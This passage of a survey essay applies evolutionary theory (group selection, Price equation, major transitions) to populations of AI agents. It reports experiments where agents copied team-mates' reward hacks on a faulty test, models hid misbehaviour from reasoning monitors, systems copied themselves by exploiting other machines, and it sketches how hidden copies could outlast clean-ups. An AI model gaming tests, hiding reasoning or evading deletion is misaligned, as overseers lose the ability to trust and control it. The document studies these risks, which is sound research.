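Li and colleagues tested a second method, in which the thinker and the solver rate themselves and each other. The ratings determine how the two agents split a bonus for a right answer or the blame for a wrong one. Since the shares add up to one, an agent can increase its own only by reducing its partner's.

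This brings back competition. If the pair is right more often than wrong, an agent gains on average by overrating itself and underrating its partner. The damage is limited, because a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, while the whole bonus is only 0.2. The ratings worked slightly better than a shared reward on some benchmarks and slightly worse on others. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the ratings became less honest during training.

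#### Replacing one message

An agent can be useful overall and still send some bad messages, so Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) score individual messages in *The Trace Is the State*. Their method, C3, returns to the point just before a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message gets credit if the team does better after it than after the alternatives. The survey found no other method among its 84 works that estimated the value of single messages in this way.

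C3 discourages free-riding because a blank or copied message earns negative credit if alternative messages lead to better results. It does not create competition, because an agent can earn more credit only by writing a message that leads to a higher team score.

In a team of two, C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than MAGRPO, the better of the two established methods that Chen and colleagues compared it with. C3's estimates were also more reliable than predictions from a separate network. Its ranking of messages, based on four reruns per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for the network's ranking.

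The noise in these estimates depends on how many times the team reruns the task from each point. The number of agents does not directly affect it, whereas with a shared reward, one member's effect becomes harder to detect as the team grows. A longer task has more points to rerun, so a fixed budget allows fewer reruns at each. C3 also requires a record complete enough to restart the task from any point. Restarting is easy when agents only exchange text about a mathematics problem, but it would be harder for an Avalon-M1 organisation that had spent hours editing files and searching for information.

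#### Whether contribution scores are necessary

Avalon-M1 shows that a team can improve without any of these methods. Zarov and colleagues add that in the video game StarCraft, agents trained on the team's reward alone matched agents whose rewards were divided by contribution. They doubt that the team's reward alone will be enough for much larger teams. Long tasks, many agents and many kinds of task make the training signal noisier, and Avalon-M1 already needed hundreds of tasks in each update.

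### Selection that no one has measured

None of these studies separates the effect of selection between teams from that of selection within them, though two measurements come close. Jha and colleagues found that teams in which every member broadcast its number once scored 30 points higher than teams that used private messages. Zarov and colleagues found that organisations did best with a moderate amount of coordination, and that those that spent almost none of their working time on it, or more than 40%, scored below average. Both results show which teams training favoured, but neither compares members of the same team.

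The individually rewarded teams in the number task would suit that comparison. Researchers could record which agents sent their numbers and what each earned, then calculate the covariance between the two across team averages and inside each team. The simple model above predicts equal and opposite effects, with the penalty for sending messages making the total favour silence. Researchers could then check whether the total predicted how much sending changed at the next training step. Any difference would show how much of the change came from other sources, such as the effect of shared weights on behaviour in situations the agents had not yet met.

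## Agents that imitate one another

Behaviour can spread through a population of AI agents even if nobody retrains them. A person whose assistant does badly may switch to the model and instructions that a more successful user recommends. A new agent may start from advice that earlier agents wrote, and an agent in the middle of a task may read a team-mate's work and copy the approach. In all these cases the weights stay fixed, and text or a choice of settings passes from one agent to another.

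| Route | What the copy inherits | What selection acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Users copy a successful set-up | A choice of model and a short instruction | Set-ups, through what their agents earn |
| New agents take advice from survivors | Written strategies, which each newcomer reworks | Individual agents, through what they have accumulated |
| Rewritten prompts replace those of failed agents | A system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task | Individual agents, through their profits |
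| Agents copy team-mates during a task | A method, and often a sign that it was accepted | Pieces of text, through how many agents read and repeat them |

None of these routes copies a whole team, but selection between groups can still occur in the MLS1 sense if belonging to a better group helps an agent's text or settings spread.

Some studies use a formula to determine who copies whom. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents shared restaurant bills, and each then compared its result with that of a randomly chosen agent. The better the other agent had done, the more likely the first was to adopt its strategy. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents instead learned how their peers had fared and drew their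 own conclusions. A formula lets researchers set the strength of selection exactly, whereas the model's training also affects what spreads when the model decides.

### Copying successful set-ups

The largest of these simulations uses a formula. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user's set-up is a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (Collective or Selfish). Each model had written 512 strategies in advance for each game and attitude, first in words and then as programs. The prompts used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" for Collective strategies and "selfish" or "opportunistic" for Selfish ones. In each game, a user's assistant plays one of the programs that the user's model wrote for that game and attitude.

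The assistants play three games of 20 rounds each. They cannot communicate, and they see only how many of the others cooperated in earlier rounds.

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, a contribution costs one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes.
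- In the common resource game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. Restrained agents take half as much as the others. The stock recovers fully if everyone is restrained and disappears in one round if nobody is.

In each generation, the agents play in randomly formed groups until all have played at least four games. Each user then compares payoffs with one random other user and copies that user's set-up with probability

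1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)).

The gap is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Willis and colleagues set β, the strength of selection, to 1. The chance of copying is then 50% when payoffs are equal and 73% when the gap is largest, so users often copy someone who did worse. A user who copies gets the other's model and attitude but not their program, and draws a new program from the same stock. The model and the attitude each have a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random.

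Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total reward the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Collective set-ups | Welfare | Most common set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
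| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

In groups of 64, Selfish set-ups took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. In groups of four, Collective set-ups stayed common in two of the games, and Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection was probably the reason. Small random groups are more likely than large ones to consist entirely of Collective agents, and these all-Collective groups may do well enough to make up for the losses of Collective agents in other groups.

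Agents with a Selfish attitude may still behave cooperatively. In the public goods game, each contribution adds one unit to the group's total, so a welfare of 65% means that agents contributed 65% of the time. Collective agents made up 40% of the population, so even if they always contributed, the Selfish agents must have contributed in at least two rounds out of five on average.

### Testing the group-selection explanation

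The public goods game has b = 2 and c = 1. In random groups of four, r × b is 0.5, so an agent that always contributes earns half a unit less per round than one that never does, a gap of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. When two such users compare payoffs, the contributor copies the defector 56% of the time, and the defector copies the contributor 44%. If Collective agents always contributed and Selfish agents never did, random changes of attitude would keep only about 2% of set-ups Collective.

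Always contributing also fails in the collective-risk game. A contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other three agents also contributes. If agents act independently, the chance of this is at most 4/9, so an agent that contributes one unit gets back at most 0.89 units on average.

Weak selection and random changes could hold the Collective share at 40%, but only if the two attitudes earned almost the same. At that share, random changes add a net 0.05 percentage points per generation to the Collective side. To offset this, users must copy from Collective to Selfish only 0.2 percentage points more often than the other way, which corresponds to a payoff gap of about 0.004 on the scale, or 0.008 units per round. For comparison, an agent that cooperates until the last of 20 rounds and then defects gains 0.025 units per round. Random changes therefore explain how an attitude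 that earns slightly less can survive, but they don't explain why the payoff gap was so small.

Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection. The table gives the share of Collective set-ups in groups of four, with welfare in brackets.

| Strength of selection (β) | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% (71%) | 26% (67%) | 61% (83%) |
| 1 | 40% (65%) | 18% (57%) | 56% (91%) |
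| 4 | 18% (49%) | 24% (56%) | 12% (94%) |

An attitude with no effect on payoffs would average a 50% share, because random changes work equally in both directions. In the public goods game, the Collective share falls from 53% under the weakest selection to 40% and then 18% as selection gets stronger. Selection as a whole therefore worked against the Collective attitude at the two higher strengths. Group selection may have offset most of the payoff lost by holding that attitude, but not all of it. A constant disadvantage of about half a percent of the payoff range would account for both the 40% and the 18%.

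The common resource game is different. Strong selection removed the Collective attitude and left 87% of users with Gemini's Selfish strategies. Welfare was still 94%, because groups of four playing only these strategies use the resource sustainably.

#### Strategies that depend on what others do

Most of the programs respond to the previous round, which can make cooperation advantageous even when groups form at random. Suppose some agents contribute in the first round, and in later rounds only if all the others in their group contributed in the round before. The rest never contribute. A group of four conditional agents contributes in all 20 rounds, and each member earns 40 units. In a mixed group, contributions stop after the first round, and each conditional agent earns one unit less than each defector.

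If a share p of the population is conditional, a conditional agent's three partners are all conditional with probability p³, in which case it gains 19 units over the later rounds. Its other disadvantage is the half unit it loses by contributing in the first round. Conditional agents therefore spread if

19 × p³ > 0.5,

which is true when p is above about 30%. In groups of 64, all 63 partners must be conditional, and p has to exceed 95%. Conditional strategies could therefore explain why cooperation survived in groups of four and collapsed in groups of 64.

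Conditional agents work by making the members of a group act alike. At p = 50%, they are still spread among the groups at random, with r = 1/4. But on average, a conditional agent contributes in 3.4 more rounds than a defector, and its group's average contribution is 2.6 rounds higher than that of a defector's group. The ratio of the two differences is 0.78, whereas it would be 1/4 if agents ignored one another. Multiplying 0.78 by b gives 1.56, which is more than c.

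Conditional play therefore spreads through group selection in Wilson's sense. Conditional agents do worse than the defectors in every mixed group and spread only because groups without defectors do so much better. Their strategies turn small differences in membership into large differences in behaviour between groups. Zhang and Perc likewise found that cooperation became established only when agents could respond to their group.

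Among the real strategies, Gemini's Collective programs in the public goods game were on average closest to the rule in the example, whereas those of Claude and GPT were closer to cooperating if even one other agent had cooperated. Many Selfish programs also cooperated for a while. A typical Gemini one starts by defecting, may join in once at least half the group contributes, and always defects in the last round. Such agents benefit from sustained cooperation and then gain a little more by defecting at the end, which could explain why Collective agents earned slightly less.

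By the same balance calculation, Collective agents in groups of 64 would have to lose about 0.12 units per round for the Collective share to stay at 11%. They would lose roughly that much if they contributed in the first two or three of 20 rounds and then stopped, which may be what happens in the large groups.

Researchers could determine whether assortment of this kind sustained cooperation by recording, for Collective and Selfish agents separately, how often the agents contributed and how often their whole groups did. They would then divide the difference between the two group rates by the difference between the two agent rates. Collective agents earn more than Selfish ones exactly when this ratio is above 1/2. To find out how much the result depends on conditional play, researchers could run the same groups again with each program replaced by one that contributes equally often but ignores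 the others. The ratio should then fall to 1/4 and the Collective share to a few percent. Willis and colleagues have released their code but do not report these figures.

In a few games, a Collective agent may happen to meet only good partners, and playing more games averages out such luck. Raising the number of games per generation from four to 16 left the Collective share at 40% in the public goods game, which counts against an explanation based on lucky groups. The result is still consistent with conditional play, because averaging over more groups doesn't change the expected payoff of each attitude.

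### Copying within one group or across many

How many groups the users can copy from also affects what spreads. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a collective-risk game with five models. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they fail to collect 120 units together, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a given probability. Whether or not the group reaches the target, a player who contributed less than another member of the group expects to end up with more, unless a catastrophe is certain.

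Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs in groups that mixed two models, then calculated which model would dominate if agents imitated higher earners. In a population of six agents, which form a single group, Qwen3-235B would dominate, although it often stopped contributing in the last round. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected by imitation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents in random groups, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributes exactly its fair share.

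A single group leaves no room for selection between groups. When groups of n agents come from a population of N, relatedness is

r = (N − n)/(n × (N − 1)).

For groups of six, r is 0 in a population of six, 0.14 in a population of 30, and 1/6 in a very large one. The favoured model changed at a population of only seven or eight, where r is still below 0.05. In a game with a threshold, one missing contribution can make the whole group lose its savings, so even a small r can matter. The ranking of the models changed under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues left out one of the models.

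Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) that compared selection of individuals with selection of groups. Prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals and remained prosocial when it acted on groups. Willis's study could not make this comparison because its users always copied individual set-ups.

### Advice from survivors

An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), studied populations of 12 agents that play a donor game and hand down their strategies in writing. In each round, an agent can give some of its resources to a partner, who receives twice the amount. No two agents are paired twice, but a donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round and how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents read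 the survivors' strategies and write their own. This repeats for ten generations.

The agents in each population all ran on the same 2024 model. Over five runs per model, average cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Results varied widely between runs. Two of the five Claude populations did not become cooperative. Their first generations donated an average of 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three populations that did. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, like the one for conditional agents in the example above, though five runs are too few to establish one.

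The game has no competing groups, so generosity can spread only if generous agents receive more from others. Since gifts double in value, an agent that gives one more unit recovers it if others respond by giving that agent at least half a unit more. Reputation makes this possible. Consistent with this, Claude's populations gained less when agents could see only one round of past behaviour instead of three.

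Allowing agents to punish a partner, by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the partner's, also affected the populations differently. Claude's populations did better with this option and used it in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini's used it in 14% and became much poorer.

These results cover only the models and game tested. GPT-4o's cooperation declined there, but it persisted in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, where 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while their prompts were copied and altered over 100 generations. The stability of that cooperation depended on which agents interacted with which.

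### Selection and rewriting

Cooperation in the donor game might also have risen without any selection, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term. If every new agent is slightly more generous than the survivors it learned from, generosity increases even when the survivors are chosen at random.

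*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition that measures the effect of rewriting. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free but each token cost one unit.

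Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the model created its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral condition without money, two random agents per round were replaced with rewritten copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times for 25 rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
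|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The neutral condition suggests that rewriting alone made prompts more thorough, although ten runs were too few to be sure. Without this condition, selection might have seemed to explain the whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with selection than in the neutral condition, but the rise in tokens was not significantly larger, so selection may not have caused that rise.

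The neutral condition probably overstates how much rewriting contributed to the first market, because its prompts were rewritten more. It replaced two agents per round, while that market replaced an average of 0.74. The second market replaced 1.99 per round, so the comparison is fairer there. Accuracy in the second market fell even though rewriting seemed to push it up, so selection must have been strong. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one original prompt.

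Selection in the second market acted only on cost. Accuracy collapsed because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes, which is another case of a trait changing along with the one under selection. The surviving prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so none of them could have planned to save money by giving worse answers. Their wrong answers did not harm the other agents, but in a real market they would harm customers.

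### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Imitation can be much faster when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

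In some conditions, agents could open a record of their team-mates' submissions. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the table shows its results from several of them.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
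| A team-mate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

In teams that built up their own record over three rounds, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Experiments that planted a record and changed one feature at a time rule out other differences between the teams, such as the difficulty of their problems, as the main cause. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

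A record of a cheat shows other agents a method that works and how it was received. Seeing the method may be why many agents copied even rejected cheats. The "accepted" label makes others more likely to copy, as a high payoff does in Willis's simulation. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for cheating, but such explanations can be unreliable, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence of the label's effect.

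Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were honest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

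Some of the cheating may have had a cause other than imitation. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest team-mates fail the faulty test, although they had seen no cheating to copy. No agents cheated when the record was empty.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record had no labels, 20% of agents cheated after a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. When the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% cheated after the same warning. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Conversation can also spread cooperation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one agent trained to cooperate could make untrained agents more cooperative just by talking to them during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between teams.

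### Whom the cheating harms

Cheating can spread inside a team without being defection, because defection requires a loss to the team. Vaid's program labelled each submission separately, so one agent's cheating did not lower another's chance of acceptance. It also showed team-mates how to get their own work accepted. The cheating harmed whoever had set the rule and wanted working code.

Depending on the scoring, the same act could help the team or be defection. Suppose a team has four members, and an honest program fails the faulty test and earns nothing, while one that cheats earns one point.

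| How the work is scored | Cheater's gain | Effect on the other three together | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member keeps its own points | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The team shares all points equally | +0.25 | +0.75 | +1 |
| Each member keeps its points, but the bad code later costs the team two points, shared equally | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Cheating is defection only under the last arrangement, where selection between teams would oppose it while selection within teams favoured it. Under the other two, teams with more cheating agents score higher, so copying the best teams would spread cheating faster. Sharing the reward would not prevent this, just as it did not stop the Avalon-M1 organisations that fetched forbidden solutions from the internet. Selection between groups can discourage cheating only if bad work lowers the group's score.

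Vaid's results therefore show how quickly a forbidden behaviour can spread by imitation, but they do not measure selection for defection. An experiment could measure it by giving agents the payoffs in the table and checking whether cheating still spreads when it lowers the payoffs of the cheater's team-mates. It would also have to check whether agents take the payoffs into account, since a model that only repeats accepted work might cheat equally often under all three arrangements.

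### Why identical weights do not prevent the spread

In most of Vaid's experiments, all the agents ran on the same weights, yet the same model cheated 7% of the time in one situation and 96% in another. Weights determine how an agent responds to its context, and the contexts differed. Relatedness measured on weights is 1 in such a team, so no member's weights can replace another's. But selection can act on the text in the record whatever the weights are, because that text varies, agents copy it, and it affects what they do next.

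Identical weights may even help cheating spread, because text that leads one agent to cheat will probably have the same effect on every other copy in a similar situation. A team that mixed gpt-5.6-luna with Claude Opus 5.5 would contain members that do not pass the cheat on, although Vaid did not test mixed teams.

Cheating spreads less when a fresh agent takes over with only the previous agent's notes. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, although the record for that problem was empty. If the first problem's record had been empty too, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over for the new problem, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. A short note acts as a bottleneck, like the single cell from which an animal grows, because it carries over much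 less of what happened before. A shared record that every new agent reads in full does not create this bottleneck.

Agents can still copy a rejected cheat if it stays in the record. Honeybee workers, by contrast, eat the eggs they police, so those eggs leave no offspring. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

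## Whether AI populations could become evolutionary individuals, and what that would mean for people

A team of AI agents could become an evolutionary individual only if its parts stopped spreading separately and reached new teams only together. Parts spread separately when, for example, an agent copies a team-mate's cheat or a user copies a successful set-up. Biologists call the change to spreading only together a major transition in individuality. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) explains that entities which once reproduced independently become components of a new unit and share its reproductive fate. In this way, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and some insects into colonies.

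In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as the cells of a body do, while in an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join together. For example, an ancient bacterium partnered with another microbe, an archaeon, and eventually became the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy. Relatives mainly need a way to reproduce as a group, but unrelated partners also have to align their reproductive interests. Copies of one model would face the fraternal problem, while teams that combine different models, or models and people, would face the egalitarian one.

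### What would count among AI agents

Rainey's standard is that whole groups must vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Pairs of agents would not meet it if developers copied the best planners and the best checkers separately and then combined them into new pairs. A transition would have occurred if planners and checkers spread only as pairs, new pairs resembled the ones they came from, and better pairs produced more new pairs. It would have gone further if neither agent could do useful work with another partner, just as a mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genes, cannot live outside a cell.

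A team that a program assembles for one task and then dissolves, like an Avalon-M1 organisation, leaves no offspring, so it is not an evolutionary individual, however well its members cooperate. Many AI systems are even more loosely organised. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler on systems that call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them.

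A developer could decide to copy teams only as wholes, which would give them parents and offspring. But *Design for an Individual* holds that an explanation of a transition must start from selection on the existing parts and cannot presuppose the whole, as the developer's rule does. Dropping the rule would be a good test of whether the teams remain individuals without it. If single agents then spread faster than teams, the teams had been individuals only because the developer enforced the rule.

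### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026, what would happen if AI systems evolved by natural selection. Eörs Szathmáry had developed the theory of major transitions with John Maynard Smith. The paper distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

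Developers already act as breeders when they test many variants of a prompt and alter the best ones. The classic digital ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. In it, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and Ray set no goal for them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites evolved that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Hosts became resistant, and parasites of the parasites followed. Cooperative programs also appeared, and then cheats invaded them.

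Müller and colleagues do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI system deceive them or get out of their control. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million unwanted copies of an agent are running, and ten of them have a variation that helps them hide. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors of both kinds then multiply equally fast. After three clean-ups, the share that can hide has risen from 1 in 100,000 to more than half. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this is why the researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over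 the reproduction of AI systems.

Müller and colleagues see early signs of a major transition, including teams of agents that begin to function as higher-level units. They also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), agrees that agent teams make it unclear what counts as a "single" AI, but points out that growing complexity and reorganisation also happen in ordinary evolution.

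Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a major transition. Rainey's 2023 paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes transitions that change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new unit of selection. AI could bring about the first kind without any team of agents becoming an individual.

### Domesticated or feral

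In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already disputed the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition among developers amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish AIs. They reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and becomes less so the more that intelligent agents direct it. Developers and customers select AI systems for traits such as obedience, much as people domesticated animals. But Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could gravely endanger people.

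In July 2026, the same journal published a letter in which Boudry applied this argument to *Evolvable AI*. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also by Boudry, sets out the argument at greater length. One point of dispute is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues regard it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that this is breeding, because the agents reproduce according to their scores on coding benchmarks that people chose.

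Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody controls this breeding centrally. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. A platform may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at hacking. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs in different directions, and a harmful AI bred by a criminal reflects the criminal's intentions. This is a fair point about where the selection comes from, but it weakens the reassurance. "Domesticated" then means only that an AI suits whoever selected it, and such an AI can still harm other people.

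In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

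Boudry responds that breeders have always selected on outward traits without understanding what produced them. Boudry also denies that current models deceive in the biological sense. A deceptive moth's genes spread because the deception works, whereas fooling a user does not lead to more copies of a deployed model.

That is true of a model whose weights stay fixed and whose users do not influence what gets copied. During training, however, an answer that fools the grader earns reward and becomes more likely, so selection can favour deception even though people control every step. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalised misbehaviour that was visible in models' reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

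Breeding can also go wrong without any deception. In Lo and Zhao's model (*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, 2026), agents generate variants of themselves and keep those that an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. For example, suppose two actions each succeed half the time, and all agents in a lineage face the same conditions at once. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if half its agents choose each action. If the evaluator instead scores a 90–10 split highest, the lineage's typical growth factor per generation is only 60% of the best possible.

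### What the two scenarios imply for groups

The exchange is not mainly about group selection, but both arguments have consequences for it. A developer who scores whole teams and copies the best ones is doing what William Muir did when he bred hens by selecting whole cages. On Boudry's view, the resulting teams should be as docile as Muir's hens, provided that people select for docility. On the view of Müller and colleagues, a team selected for capability could become harder to control than any of its members. A team can divide a task so that no single agent's work looks suspicious, and an evaluator who sees only the final result would miss how the team achieved it.

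Cohesive groups would not arise automatically in an ecosystem. Cheats invaded Tierra's cooperative programs, just as defectors took over Hermsen's colonies. Something would first have to suppress selection inside the group. In software, a bottleneck could do this if each new team started from one set of weights and without its parent's accumulated text. Reproducing as a group is harder, because the team would have to obtain computing power and set up a similar successor without a developer's help.

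Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking how close a system is to evolving by itself. They would assess whether it can:

- create new instances of itself;
- retain prompts, memories, tools or code that later instances inherit;
- vary what it passes on, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself;
- come under selection, whether from rewards, markets or attempts to shut it down;
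- reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computing or robots.

They also want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and model versions. These records would need to include which parts people or agents copied together for anyone to identify a group that reproduces as a unit. Separate family trees for each prompt and model could look the same whether the parts stayed together or were recombined at every step.

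### Humans and AI as one individual

People might also become parts of the new individual. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing interdependence could eventually expose humans and AI to selection as one unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible division of labour in which humans would provide reproduction and energy and AI would handle information. It lists AI's influence on people's choice of partners, careers and education among the early signs.

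Dependence alone would not create a joint individual. In his 2026 paper, Rainey sets out three routes, which differ in what reproduces:

- AI systems might persist and improve without reproducing, as current language models largely do. They could change which people have more children, but there would be no human–AI offspring for selection to act on.
- AI systems might reproduce as independent lineages and form partnerships with people. The partners' interests could diverge, so the partnership would need some form of policing, sanctions or choice of partner.
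- Children might inherit AI systems derived from those of their parents. If the systems kept what they had learned from the parents, the human–AI pair would have a line of descent of its own.

Rainey regards the third route as the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage itself produces a new component and then makes it part of what it inherits. A social rule that reliably passed the AI from parent to child would be enough, even if the AI never entered anyone's genes. Rainey warns that people could overlook such a change because the AI would first appear as a product or tool and remain familiar as it became part of inheritance.

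A component that starts inside a lineage can also come to harm it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer. A facial tumour in Tasmanian devils began as one animal's own cells and now spreads between animals as a separate, evolving lineage.

Selection on human–AI pairs would need the AI parts to differ between families and to stay different for at least a human generation. If families replaced their assistants every year with the model everyone else was using, the inherited AI would vary so little between families that selection could not act on it. Personal records and settings might last longer than the models.

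Companies could meet the requirements much sooner. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, somebody could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people. The new company would resemble its parent, and markets would favour the systems that produced the most successful descendants. Rainey expects such companies would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

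If humans and AI became parts of one evolutionary individual, humans could end up in the position of the mitochondrion. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium, but the other partner gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the cell. Rainey argues that having created AI would not entitle humans to the controlling position, since selection on the whole does not depend on where its parts came from. Hochberg is less worried and says such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. But greater stability of the whole would not necessarily benefit the parts that lost their independence. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper does not predict a human–AI transition and only clarifies how one could be recognised.

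### Cooperation against outsiders

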